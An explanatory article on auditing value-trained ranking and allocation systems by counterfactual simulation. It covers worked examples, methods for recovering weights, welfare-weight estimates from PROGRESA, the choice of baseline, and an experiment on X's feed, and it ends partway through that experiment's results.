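# Using counterfactual simulation to find out whom a value-trained system disadvantages

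## What the audit compares, and why

Organisations increasingly leave part of a decision to software that ranks patients, job applicants or posts. The ranking depends on numbers that set how much each consideration counts, such as how far one patient's medical need outweighs another's years of waiting. Designers can set these numbers by hand, but in a *value-trained system* they fit them to people's judgements or behaviour. The numbers are the system's *value weights*, and they can apply to considerations (need, distance) or to types of person. A *rater* is someone whose judgements serve as training data. Chat models are also value-trained systems, because developers use *preference training* to train a language model to produce the answers that raters prefer.

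An audit by counterfactual simulation runs a value-trained system and some other rule on the same cases, then identifies who does worse under the learned weights. Designers usually know where their weights came from and can often print them out, but they can't tell from this which people the weights move down the ranking.

One example of how such weights are set comes from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteer drivers take surplus food from shops and caterers to shelters and food pantries. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to compare pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty rate, time since the last donation and a few other features. A program used each person's answers to fit a weight for each feature, then scored recipients by multiplying each feature by its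 weight and adding the results. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand and keep whichever version they thought better matched their views. For every donation, each person's model ranked all the eligible recipients, and a voting rule called the Borda count combined the rankings by giving each recipient points for its position in each one. The more weight distance gets relative to need, the shorter the drivers' trips, but the more the system favours recipients in wealthier areas, where many donors are.

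### Three applicants, two places

Suppose a service has two places and three applicants, each with a score from 0 to 1 for need and another for waiting time. The service currently weights the two scores equally. This is the *baseline*, the rule or system whose outcomes an auditor compares with those of the value-trained system (people dispute whether any baseline is neutral; this one is the rule in force). The service then collects judgements from raters and fits new weights to them, getting 0.8 for need and 0.2 for waiting time.

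| Applicant | Need | Waiting time | Score with equal weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Cy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Equal weights, the baseline, give the places to Ben and Cy, while the learned weights give them to Ana and Cy. Ben is the *displaced person* because he gets a place under the baseline but not under the learned weights. Lenders make the same comparison when they replace a credit model. They call people in Ben's position "swap-outs" and people in Ana's "swap-ins" (Experian, *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes*, 2018).

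An *aggregate metric*, one number for the whole population, can hide Ben's loss. Two people get a place under either set of weights. Average need among those served rises from 0.55 to 0.75, which a designer might report as the success of the new weights. Total scores don't show which rule is better, because each rule's choice has the higher total under its own weights. With the learned weights, Ana and Cy total 1.36 and Ben and Cy total 1.18; with equal weights, Ana and Cy total 1.15 and Ben and Cy total 1.30. Ben's loss may be justified, since Ana's need is much greater than his, but someone who read only the aggregates would not know to ask whether it was.

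The number of allocations that have the same total but serve different people grows quickly with the number of people involved. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ten people, six of them qualified, compete for five places. There are 60 ways to fill the places with four qualified people and one unqualified person. All 60 have the same utility, measured as the share of places that go to qualified people, but each serves a different set of people.

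Published evaluations of value-trained systems mostly report only aggregate results. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) trained an allocation policy on the average of weights learned from 26 people recruited through academic communities, and simulated it against current US policy on patient records from April to December 2019. Average life years gained per donor heart rose from 4.5 to 10.1. The share of patients who received a transplant within a year of joining the list rose only from 45.4 to 47.5 per cent, and transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups also rose. These are large gains if the simulator is right. But it is hard to see how the years gained per heart could more than double, with so little change in the number of transplants, unless many hearts went to different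 patients. The averages do not identify the patients who would have received a heart under the current policy but not under the new one.

In the Pittsburgh study, Lee and colleagues ran the combined stakeholder models over 1,760 past donations and compared the outcome with what human dispatchers had done. The Gini index of inequality between recipient organisations, on which 0 means equal shares and 100 means that one organisation receives everything, fell from 68 to 42. The median number of donations per organisation rose from two to four. The most that any organisation received fell from 59 to 20, so at least one would have lost 39 or more donations in five months. This may be the intended result, since the charity wanted a more even spread and the researchers attribute the old skew partly to dispatchers falling back on recipients they had used recently. It would still be a large loss for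 the people who ate there. Staff of the recipient organisations represented these clients, who had no direct part in setting the weights.

### Why the weights are hard to read

Even with three applicants, the effect of a weight is difficult to guess. As the weight on need rises from 0.5 and the weight on waiting falls to match, nothing changes until about 0.57. Between there and 0.75, Ana and Ben hold the two places and Cy is out; at 0.7, for example, the scores are 0.69, 0.62 and 0.60. Above 0.75, Cy replaces Ben. Cy's score stays at 0.60 throughout, but Cy loses a place when Ana's score rises past it and regains one when Ben's falls below it. A designer who tested 0.7 and then settled on 0.8 would wrongly believe that Cy, rather than Ben, was left out.

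Computer scientists who study scoring rules have built similar cases that compare groups instead of individuals. In an example from *Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling* (2019), a designer gives two attributes equal weight because that seems sensible, and the top three candidates all come from Chicago and none from Detroit. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025) describes an admissions officer who has to change equal weights to 0.6 and 0.4 to bring a protected group's share of the selected applicants close enough to its share of the pool. Both examples are invented, so they show that the effect can occur but not how often.

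Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If a service adds a third score that tends to rise with need, such as the number of recent hospital visits, need is partly counted twice, whatever its official weight. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured this in six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. An indicator's declared importance was often very different from its actual influence on the results. In many cases, because of the correlations, no set of non-negative weights would have produced the importance the developers had announced. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) makes the same point about equal weights: an indicator that correlates more strongly with the others contributes more to the variation in the total, so correlation creates implicit weights that nobody chose.

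Learning the weights adds another problem, because raters disagree and the fitting procedure has to combine their judgements. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of judgements about humanitarian aid, warns that a single score fitted to raters from many cultures could return a rule that none of those cultures holds. The heart study shows a mild version of this. The average weight on transplant rates for patients who are hard to match biologically was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so some participants must have given those rates far more weight than the final policy does.

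The 26 participants chose between pairs of system-wide results, such as total life years and miles of transport, rather than between patients. An optimiser then worked out who should get which heart. Zilberstein and colleagues defend this division of labour. They argue that people should say what they want the system to achieve, and that asking them whether patient A should come before patient B, as researchers have done for kidney exchange among other things, confuses the means with the end. That is a reasonable argument about whose judgement to trust on which question, but the design meant that no participant saw what kind of patient would move down the list, let alone approved it.

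### Changing the rule and changing the person

"Counterfactual" has two meanings in work on fair decisions, and an auditor needs to distinguish them. A *policy counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people under a different decision rule. An *attribute counterfactual* is what the same rule would have decided if one of the person's attributes had been different. Comparing Ben's outcomes under two sets of weights uses a policy counterfactual. Changing Ben's sex in the file and rescoring him with the same weights would give an attribute counterfactual.

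*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) divides the formal definitions of fairness in nearly the same way, into those based on altering decisions and those based on altering protected attributes. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) also draws this distinction and works only with altered decisions. The best-known definition based on altering attributes is in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), under which a decision is fair to someone if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group.

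*Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) is a large policy counterfactual from mortgage lending. It compares US borrowers' risk of default as predicted by a traditional statistical model and by machine learning. These models learn from repayment records, so they are not value-trained, but the comparison has the same form. According to the economists' VoxEU summary, the data covered about 10 million loans, and the machine-learning model rated about 65 per cent of White and Asian borrowers as less risky than the traditional model had, compared with about 50 per cent of Black and Hispanic borrowers. Neither model had race as an input, so an audit that only edited a race field would have found no difference. The result also depends on which outcome is measured. In the study's simulation of the market, machine learning made interest rates more unequal between groups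 but helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, an August paper, does the opposite: the rule stays and the applicant changes. The method divides an applicant's features into merit features, such as education and weekly hours, and protected traits with their proxies, meaning features that closely track a trait such as race. It sets the protected features to the values of the favoured group, leaves merit alone, and queries the scoring system again. If s(x) is the applicant's original score and s(x′) the score after the change, the shift is

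Δ = s(x) − s(x′),

and the auditor flags any decision where one of the two scores clears the cut-off and the other does not. This takes two queries per applicant and no access to the weights. One rejected applicant scored 28.1 points, and 66.3 once the method had neutralised the markers for sex, race and age over forty. The itemised explanation is weaker than the flag. It attributes 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, or 21.5 in all, because it comes from a linear approximation of the scorer. An applicant who asked for reasons would get little more than half of them.

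Barach had no vendor's product to test and so trained stand-in models on public data. The main model uses US census records and treats an income above $50,000 as advancing to the next round. The change flipped 8.0 per cent of its decisions, but only 0.9 per cent were rejections that became advances. The rest were advances that became rejections, which is surprising because the method is supposed to give everyone the favoured group's values. The method worked well for directing human reviewers. The 5 per cent of decisions with the largest shifts contained 55 per cent of the wronged applicants, compared with 6 per cent when reviewers chose cases by group membership. Reversing every flagged decision raised women's rate of advancing from 8 to 45 per cent of men's, still far below the 80 per cent threshold in the American four-fifths rule. Education and working hours also differ between the groups,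 and the method does not change them.

Such an audit would find nothing wrong in Ben's case. The rule uses only need and waiting time, so changing his sex or race leaves his score at 0.58 and he still doesn't get a place. Only comparing this rule with the earlier one shows that he had a place before.

The policy counterfactual can also miss a disadvantage that both rules impose. Suppose the old rule and the learned one both deduct 0.2 from anyone with a certain postcode, and Cy lives there. Cy's score falls to 0.40 under both, both serve Ana and Ben, and an auditor who compares the rules reports that nobody is displaced. Changing Cy's postcode restores the 0.60, which is enough for a place under either rule. Because there are only two places, Cy would then displace Ana under equal weights and Ben under the learned ones. Barach's method checks each applicant against a fixed cut-off, so its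 results don't show who would be displaced.

A changed decision does not by itself prove that a rule is unfair. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) had four language models rank simulated patients whose records contained fields linked to a hidden group. Because they had generated the records, they knew exactly how much each field predicted about a patient's risk. They switched one patient's group-linked fields to the other group's values and measured how much each model's chance of choosing that patient changed. When the fields predicted nothing, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's chance changed by 24 points, and almost all of that shift was unwarranted. When the fields did predict risk, it changed by a similar 21 points, but this was about right, since the chance given by a statistical model fitted to the same examples changed by 23.

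It is also hard to define what changing someone's race means, a task Nilforoshan and colleagues call "rife with challenges". An auditor can change the name on an application, but the applicant's schooling and income may also have depended on race, and someone has to decide whether to change those too. Policy counterfactuals avoid this difficulty because an organisation can actually replace one rule with another. Their weakness is that records only show what happened to people under the rule in force, so the auditor has to estimate what would have happened under a different one.

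### The steps of an audit

1. Recover the value weights that the system actually applies, which may differ from those its designers state.
2. Choose the baseline.
3. Build the simulation and put the same people through both rules. A *replay* runs a new rule over recorded past cases. A *discrete-event simulation* steps through arrivals, decisions and departures in time order, so that today's decision can alter tomorrow's queue. *Coupled runs* give both rules the same arrivals and random draws, so that any difference comes from the rules. An *off-policy estimate* uses data collected under an old rule to estimate how a new one would perform.
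4. Measure gains and losses person by person, and only then by group.
5. Judge whether the losses are acceptable, and decide what to do about those that are not.

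## Finding out which values the system applies

The weights a system uses may be recorded in a policy document or in the output of a fitting program. If they aren't recorded anywhere, the auditor has to infer them from past decisions.

### Weights on paper

Some systems have written weights. The composite score that the US adopted for ranking lung patients gives 15 per cent to "candidate biology" and 20 per cent to "patient access", as Valapour and colleagues report. Even written percentages mean little until the auditor knows how the system measures each input. Suppose the service that chose between Ana, Ben and Cy keeps its equal weights but records need on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. The scores become 4.60 for Ana, 2.95 for Ben and 3.30 for Cy. Ana and Cy get the places, just as they did under the learned weights of 0.8 and 0.2, although the written weights are still equal.

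An input can also contain a value judgement. The older US lung allocation score combined a patient's expected survival over the next year with and without a transplant. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) explains that the score counted survival without a transplant twice as heavily. Anyone who gave weight to the score was therefore already putting the prevention of deaths on the waiting list ahead of survival after surgery.

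The most useful check is to rescore past cases with the weights printed in the document and see whether the resulting ranking matches the system's. If it doesn't, the document is out of date or leaves something out, such as a rule that excludes some people before scoring.

### Weights learned from comparisons

Most people find it easier to choose between two candidates than to put a number on each. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each option i a positive score p_i and sets the probability that a rater prefers i to j at

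P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Researchers have scored profiles of kidney patients this way, and the reward models used in preference training rest on the same formula.

Suppose raters compare three kinds of applicant: A is in urgent need, B has waited five years, and C lives nearby. They compare each pair 100 times.

| Pair | Share who chose the first | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
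| A or B | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| A or C | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| B or C | 0.58 | 0.59 |

With A's score fixed at 1, the odds of 0.63 to 0.37 suggest a score of 0.59 for B, and the odds of 0.72 to 0.28 suggest 0.39 for C. Raters would then choose B over C at odds of 1.51 to 1, but the actual odds were 1.38 to 1. No three scores match all the answers, so the fitting program looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Under those scores, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 135 of its 200 comparisons, B won 95 and C won 70. The program can start with every score at 1 and repeatedly apply

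p_i ← W_i / Σ_j [ n_ij / (p_i + p_j) ],

where W_i is the number of wins for i and n_ij the number of times raters compared i with j. After one pass the scores stand in the ratio 1 to 0.70 to 0.52, after two passes 1 to 0.62 to 0.44, and they settle at 1, 0.57 and 0.40.

Only the ratios between scores are meaningful. Multiplying every score by 100, to get 100, 57 and 40, gives the same probabilities, but adding 1 to every score would lower the predicted share for A over B from 0.64 to 0.56. Each survey also sets its own unit, so an auditor can't compare a 0.40 from one survey with a 0.40 from another.

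The ratios measure how far raters agree, not how strongly any of them feels. If every rater thought A slightly more deserving than B, A would win every comparison and the ratio would have no upper limit. A system that adds up scores would also serve two Bs (1.14 in total) ahead of one A, although no rater compared one person with two. The designer made that trade-off by choosing to add scores, and an auditor should record it as the designer's decision.

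When the options have measured features, as in the Pittsburgh food study, the program can set p_i = exp(w₁x_i1 + w₂x_i2 + …), where each x is a feature and each w is the value weight on it. Fitting this model to the raters' answers recovers the values the raters expressed. To find the values the system applies, the auditor can show the system the same pairs and fit the model to its choices. If the two sets of weights differ, something changed between the survey and the finished system.

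### Asking people about criteria

The analytic hierarchy process asks about considerations instead of people. Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, set out the method and its scale from 1 to 9, on which 1 means that two criteria matter equally, 3 that one matters moderately more, and 9 that it matters overwhelmingly more. Someone who answers 3 for need over waiting time, 5 for need over distance and 2 for waiting time over distance produces this table:

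| | Need | Waiting time | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 1 | 3 | 5 | 65% |
| Waiting time | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 23% |
| Distance | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 12% |

With three criteria, the analyst can calculate the weights by multiplying the numbers in each row of the table, taking the cube root of each product, and dividing each root by the sum of all three. For larger tables, Saaty uses the principal eigenvector, a set of weights that is only scaled by a common factor λ when the table is multiplied by it.

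The analyst also uses λ to test whether the answers are consistent. Answers of 3 and 2 imply that need is 6 times as important as distance, but this person said 5. Perfectly consistent answers about n criteria give λ = n. The analyst calculates (λ − n)/(n − 1) and divides it by the average of the same quantity for random answers, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. The usual standard is a result below 0.10, and *A Multi-Criteria Decision Support Framework for Prioritizing the Repair of Failed Medical Devices* (2026) applies it to a hospital's repair queue. Here λ is 3.004 and the result is 0.003. If the person had called need and distance equally important, the result would have been 0.32, and the analyst would have asked again.

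Passing that test does not make the weights meaningful. Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, see a fundamental problem in what the eigenvector's numbers mean. One difficulty lies in the questions themselves, because "need matters three times as much as waiting time" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much need and how many years.

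Analysts can also use the method to score the candidates, but then adding or removing one candidate can reverse the order of two others. *Market Competitiveness Evaluation of Mechanical Equipment with a Pairwise Comparisons Hierarchical Model* lists this problem among the standing controversies. In Saaty's original version, the candidates' scores on each criterion sum to one, so a new candidate shrinks the existing scores by different proportions on different criteria. A service can avoid this by taking only the weights from the method and scoring each person on a fixed scale.

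### Weights implicit in decisions

Many rules contain trade-offs that nobody stated as numbers. Economists have long inferred such numbers from government policy. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) traces the practice to Christiansen, who in 1977 reversed the standard problem of finding the best tax for given values and inferred the values from observed taxes.

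US lung allocation in 2018 was such a case. The rules sorted the candidates for each donated lung into 36 classes by distance, age and blood type, and ordered people within each class by medical priority. Stewart and colleagues estimated how much weight this gave distance relative to urgency. They took 6,466 rankings for adult donors, with about 400 candidates in each, and fitted a rank-ordered logit. This extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole lists by treating the top candidate as chosen over everyone else, the next as chosen over everyone remaining, and so on. Being 143 nautical miles closer to the donor counted as much as 25 points on the medical score.

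The study ranks distance as by far the most important factor, but that ranking depends on multiplying each coefficient by the full range of its input, and distances ran to 4,415 nautical miles. Over the first 550 miles, distance affects a candidate less than the full range of the medical score does.

The recovered weights are also only an approximation. Under the real rules, a patient 200 miles away with a medical score of 50 came before a patient 251 miles away with a score of 90, because a zone boundary lay at 250 miles. The fitted weights reverse that order. On average, the fitted and actual rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so they ordered about one pair of candidates in ten differently. An auditor who simulated the old policy with these weights could mistake that error for an effect of the new policy. When the real rule exists as code, it is better to run that code and use the recovered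 weights only to explain the rule.

UNOS, the organisation that ran the matching system, used the recovered weights to show its lung committee what the old rules implied. It also used the analytic hierarchy process to help set new ones.

### Benefiting more and counting for more

An exchange rate between miles and points shows how a rule ranks people, but not why some come first. They might gain more from the service, or the rule might give more weight to a given gain when it goes to them. Suppose households in one group would gain 30 from a grant and households in another would gain 20, and the rule gives the first group 1.2 times the priority of the second. A rule that valued everyone's gains equally would give the first group 1.5 times the priority, so this rule ranks that group higher but counts each unit of its gain 20 per cent less.

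In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) separated the two explanations in the case of PROGRESA. From 1997, this Mexican programme paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. Within poor communities, a poverty score decided which households were eligible. To build the score, officials classified households as poor or not poor by income, then found characteristics that predicted the classification, so nobody chose a weight for indigenous households, for example. Yet the score ranked indigenous households 60.6 log points higher than otherwise similar households, a factor of about 1.8.

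The method has two steps, and the first is to estimate how much each household gains. PROGRESA made this unusually easy because the government had randomly picked 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, while the others waited until 2000. On average, households in the early villages consumed about 15 log points more and their young children had fewer sick days, but school attendance changed little. The gains varied widely, and consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

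The next step is to find the values that would justify the ranking, given those gains. The model sets the value of treating household i at

ΔS_i = w(x_i) × (Σ_j b_j Δv_ij + a).

Here Δv_ij is the household's estimated gain on outcome j (consumption, health or schooling), b_j is the weight on that outcome, and a is the value of paying the household regardless of the results. The *welfare weight* w(x_i) is a value weight on a type of person, and it sets how much a gain counts when it goes to a household with characteristics x_i. Björkegren and colleagues set a = 1 and used the same kind of ranking model as the lung study to find the w and b that made the observed order of 7,767 households most probable.

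The implied welfare weight on indigenous households was 17.4 per cent lower than on others, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.2 to 22.5 per cent lower. Indigenous households ranked higher because they gained more, but by less than their extra gain would have justified. The weights on larger households, poorer households and those whose head had not finished middle school were higher.

Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a counterfactual policy that gave every household the same welfare weight, kept the estimated weights on outcomes, and served the same number of households.

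| | Actual ranking | Equal welfare weights |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for indigenous households (log scale) | 0.606 | 1.987 |
| Priority per unit of log income | −0.237 | −0.183 |
| Priority per extra household member | 0.116 | −0.022 |
| Priority if the head finished middle school | −1.007 | 0.054 |
| Average log consumption per person | 4.803 | 4.819 |
| Missed school days per child per month | 0.169 | 0.169 |
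| Sick days per child per month | 0.645 | 0.649 |

Average consumption rises by about 1.6 per cent and the other averages hardly change. But indigenous households move far up the list, while large households and those with less-educated heads lose the preference they had. The table gives priorities by characteristic, so an auditor would still have to compare the two lists to find which households lose their place.

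The two explanations for a low rank call for different remedies. If a group ranks low because the system predicts that it will benefit little, that prediction is a factual claim, which the auditor can test against outcomes. If the group ranks low because the system gives its gains less weight, better data will not help, and whoever set the weights has to defend or change them. Either explanation could apply to Ben. If the service's need score is really a forecast of who will benefit, he may have lost his place because the forecast was wrong.

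### How far to trust an inferred weight

An implied weight is not evidence of what anyone intended. The officials who designed PROGRESA's score did not have the trial results. If they underestimated how much indigenous households would gain, they could have produced the same ranking while valuing every household equally. Björkegren and colleagues accept this, and suggest that policymakers who dislike the implied weights can change the rule.

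The analyst also has to decide which characteristics the policy may favour for their own sake. To tell w from b, the model needs some characteristics that affect a household's gain but give the policy no reason to favour it. The PROGRESA study used fine details of age and sex, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Comparing households that count equally but gain different amounts then shows how much weight the policy puts on gains. If the policy did favour one of those details, or some kind of neediness that the survey missed, the analyst would attribute its choices to the wrong cause. In the paper's example, a racially biased policy could appear to favour a certain income level if the model leaves out race.

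The result also depends on how the analyst measures benefit. The main estimate uses the logarithm of consumption, so an extra peso counts for more in a poor household. The weight on indigenous households becomes positive when benefit is measured in plain pesos, or when the model uses only eligibility instead of the full ranking. In most of these versions, the weight is still well below what the ranking alone suggests. That conclusion is safer than the claim that the programme valued indigenous households less.

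Still, the estimate can show where a rule differs from public opinion. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023, and the median answers gave indigenous households a welfare weight 6.5 log points higher than others'. A revised poverty score from 2003 had already moved to almost the same figure, 6.2. In *The hidden values in government policy decisions*, a later article for general readers, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) call the exercise a "value audit" and propose that civil society groups run their own without waiting for permission. These groups would need estimates of who benefits, which are hard to get without a randomised pilot. They could assume weights for the outcomes or take them from medical research, but they would still need to know the size of the gains.

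### Carrying the uncertainty into the audit

Weights estimated from a sample have a margin of error. In the comparison of A, B and C, 100 independent judgements per pair put A's score at 1.75 times B's, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.25 to 2.45. A system that adds scores serves two Bs ahead of one A if the ratio is below 2, and the A first if it is above 2. The interval includes ratios on both sides of 2, so the survey can't establish which order the true ratio would produce.

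Both steps are uncertain for PROGRESA, because the gains are estimates too. Björkegren and colleagues accounted for this by giving the households in the sample random weights, re-estimating the gains, refitting the values, and repeating the procedure many times. Treating the estimated gains as exact would have left one source of error out of the intervals.

An auditor can also draw many plausible sets of weights, run the comparison with the baseline under each, and record how often each person loses a place. Suppose the service's learned weight on need is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.05. Cy replaces Ben once the weight passes 0.75, so Ben loses his place in about 84 per cent of draws and Cy in about 16 per cent. An auditor who used only the best estimate would name Ben and report no risk to Cy.

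Collecting more judgements reduces this kind of uncertainty but doesn't resolve disagreement between raters. With a million answers, the service could estimate the average weight on need almost exactly, but half the raters might still want 0.6 and the other half 1.0. Cy would lose the place at 0.6, and Ben would lose it at 1.0.

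## Choosing the baseline

The service that chose between Ana, Ben and Cy already had a rule in force, so its baseline was easy to find. Most organisations have several possible baselines, and whether the same learned weights help or hurt a group can depend on which one is used for comparison.

Suppose a service has 100 places and 200 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The old rule gave 70 places to A and 30 to B. The learned weights give 60 to A and 40 to B. A lottery would give each group 50 on average.

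| Baseline | Places for A | Places for B | Change for A under the learned weights | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 70 | 30 | −10 | +10 |
| Lottery | 50 | 50 | +10 | −10 |

Group B gains ten places compared with the old rule and loses ten compared with the lottery. An organisation that wanted to please everyone could show B the first comparison and A the second, and truthfully tell each group that it had gained ten places.

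These figures are also net. Suppose 18 members of A and 6 members of B lose places they had under the old rule, while 8 others from A and 16 others from B gain places. The totals still move from 70 and 30 to 60 and 40, but six of the people who lost places belong to B, the group that gained overall.

### The candidates

| Baseline | Question an auditor can answer with it |
|---|---|
| The previous rule | Who gains or loses from the change? |
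| Human deciders | Who gains or loses when software takes over from people? |
| Equal weights | What difference does it make that some considerations count for more? |
| A lottery | Whom does it help or hurt to rank people at all? |
| A chronological feed | Whose posts does a platform's ranking promote or demote? |
| The model before value training | What did the raters' preferences change? |
| No system at all | Who is better or worse off because the service exists? |

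The previous rule is usually the first baseline to try, because real people had places under it and the organisation has records of them. The auditor must name a version and its dates, since a system such as US lung allocation has had several previous rules. Comparing only with the most recent previous rule can hide a slow decline. If five successive revisions each take two places from B, each audit shows a loss of only two, although B has lost ten since the first rule. Keeping one early version as a fixed second baseline prevents this.

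When software replaces people, the natural baseline is what those people decided, as in the Pittsburgh study's comparison with human dispatchers. But an auditor can't rerun a dispatcher like a program. The records cover only the cases the dispatchers handled, and the same dispatcher might have decided differently on another day. Having two people decide the same cases independently gives a rough measure of how much human decisions vary. If they disagree on a fifth of the cases, a model that disagrees with each of them on a fifth may be no further from human practice than they are from each other.

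Equal weights are easy to run on any scoring system and look impartial, but they depend on the scale the designer picks for each input. Unless equal weights were once the rule in force, nobody has lost anything because the system uses different ones.

A lottery gives everyone the same chance, so it has no fixed list of winners. In the example, each of the 200 applicants has a 0.5 chance of a place. Someone who gets a place under the learned weights gains 0.5 against the lottery, and someone who doesn't loses 0.5. For group B, the sum is 40 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.5 = −10. No particular person is displaced, because nobody was guaranteed a place under the lottery. The auditor should use these expected values rather than a single draw, since about one draw in five would give one of the groups at least 55 places.

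The result of a lottery also depends on who applies. Suppose only 50 members of B apply, because the others have given up on the service. A lottery would then give A about 67 places and B about 33. If the learned weights still give A 60 places and B 40, B appears to gain from them.

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Researchers often use it as the baseline when auditing social media, as Milli and colleagues did for Twitter. It is simple to describe, but it favours accounts that post often or shortly before the user logs on.

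For a chat model, the auditor can compare the finished model with a copy from before preference training, if the developer kept one. This isolates what the raters' judgements changed. Developers train these models in stages, though, and the earliest version mostly continues whatever text it receives instead of answering questions. Using that version as the baseline can show where a behaviour came from, but it is a poor way to judge whether users are worse off, because nobody would have offered it to them.

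Having no system is a weak baseline for a service that hands out something scarce. Without the service, none of Ana, Ben and Cy would have a place, so no set of weights could make any of them worse off, and Ben would count as unaffected. The comparison is more useful for a social media feed, which can leave people worse off than they would be without it.

### Whether any baseline is neutral

In his 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued against treating an existing distribution as neutral. The article concerns *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Bernstein (2003) summarises Sunstein as arguing that the Court's main mistake was to believe that the market order under the common law was part of nature rather than a product of law. Because the judges measured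 new legislation against that order, they saw a limit on hours as interference and leaving hours to the market as doing nothing.

The same mistake is possible with the 100 places. B had 30 of them because somebody chose the old rule, just as somebody chose the new one. The split of 70 and 30 can still seem natural because it came first, and the move to 60 and 40 can seem like a favour to B.

Bernstein disputes the history, arguing that the Court did not regard the common law as natural, did not set out to protect the existing distribution of wealth, and abandoned *Lochner* for reasons other than recognising a mistake about baselines. In *Reply* (2003), Sunstein concedes that his article was not a work of legal history but maintains that the Court used common-law baselines to question legislation. An auditor has little need to settle this dispute, because Sunstein's point also holds for a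 school cafeteria, an example that Harvard Magazine's *Cass Sunstein on the constitution in the 21st century* (2014) describes. Whichever snack is at the front of the line becomes more popular, so the cafeteria has no neutral layout. A feed has no neutral order either, because some post has to come first.

There are still good reasons to give the previous rule special attention. In *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, a 1994 review of Sunstein's book *The Partial Constitution*, Bennett points out that Sunstein himself defends existing holdings of property. People form expectations around what they have, and those expectations help them plan and invest. Sunstein allows the status quo to stand when independent reasons support it, but Bennett objects that Sunstein never specifies what counts as a reason. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that a preference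 for the status quo is sometimes fully rational. He discusses the view that existing things of value deserve some protection because they already exist.

Members of A may have planned around places they expected under the old rule, and losing an expected place can harm them more than never having had a chance of one. This is a reason to count their losses, but it does not show that A was entitled to 70 places.

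Philosophers have a similar dispute about harm. A common definition is that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but people disagree about what "otherwise" means. Suppose a shop that planned to give its surplus bread to a shelter decides to keep it. The shelter is worse off than if the shop had followed its plan, but no worse off than if the shop had never thought of giving. Some people use what normally happens as the baseline, and others use what the person is entitled to. In the example, the service could say that it helps B because B normally gets 30 places, while B's representatives could say that it harms B because B is entitled to 50. Both sides agree on the numbers, so more data would not settle the dispute.

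An auditor doesn't need a neutral baseline to make a definite claim. People who disagree about what B deserves can still check together whether the learned weights give B ten more places than the old rule did. Sunstein's argument is a good objection to an auditor who reports that "B gained" without naming the comparison, or who assumes that the old split was fair, but not to the comparison itself. A report that names its baseline can still mislead, though, because the choice of baseline determines which losses appear. If the report compares the learned weights only with the old rule, its readers won't learn that B would do better in a lottery.

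### When the system has already changed the baseline

The system under audit can contaminate a baseline by changing the people or records that the baseline depends on. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually direct evidence of this from a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they already used. About 76 per cent used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

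This design amounts to two experiments. The researchers could measure the effect of switching on the algorithm among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
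| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Index of all these political attitudes | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |

The first three rows are in percentage points. All the effects of switching on are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of the effects of switching off are. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on how hostile they felt towards the other side.

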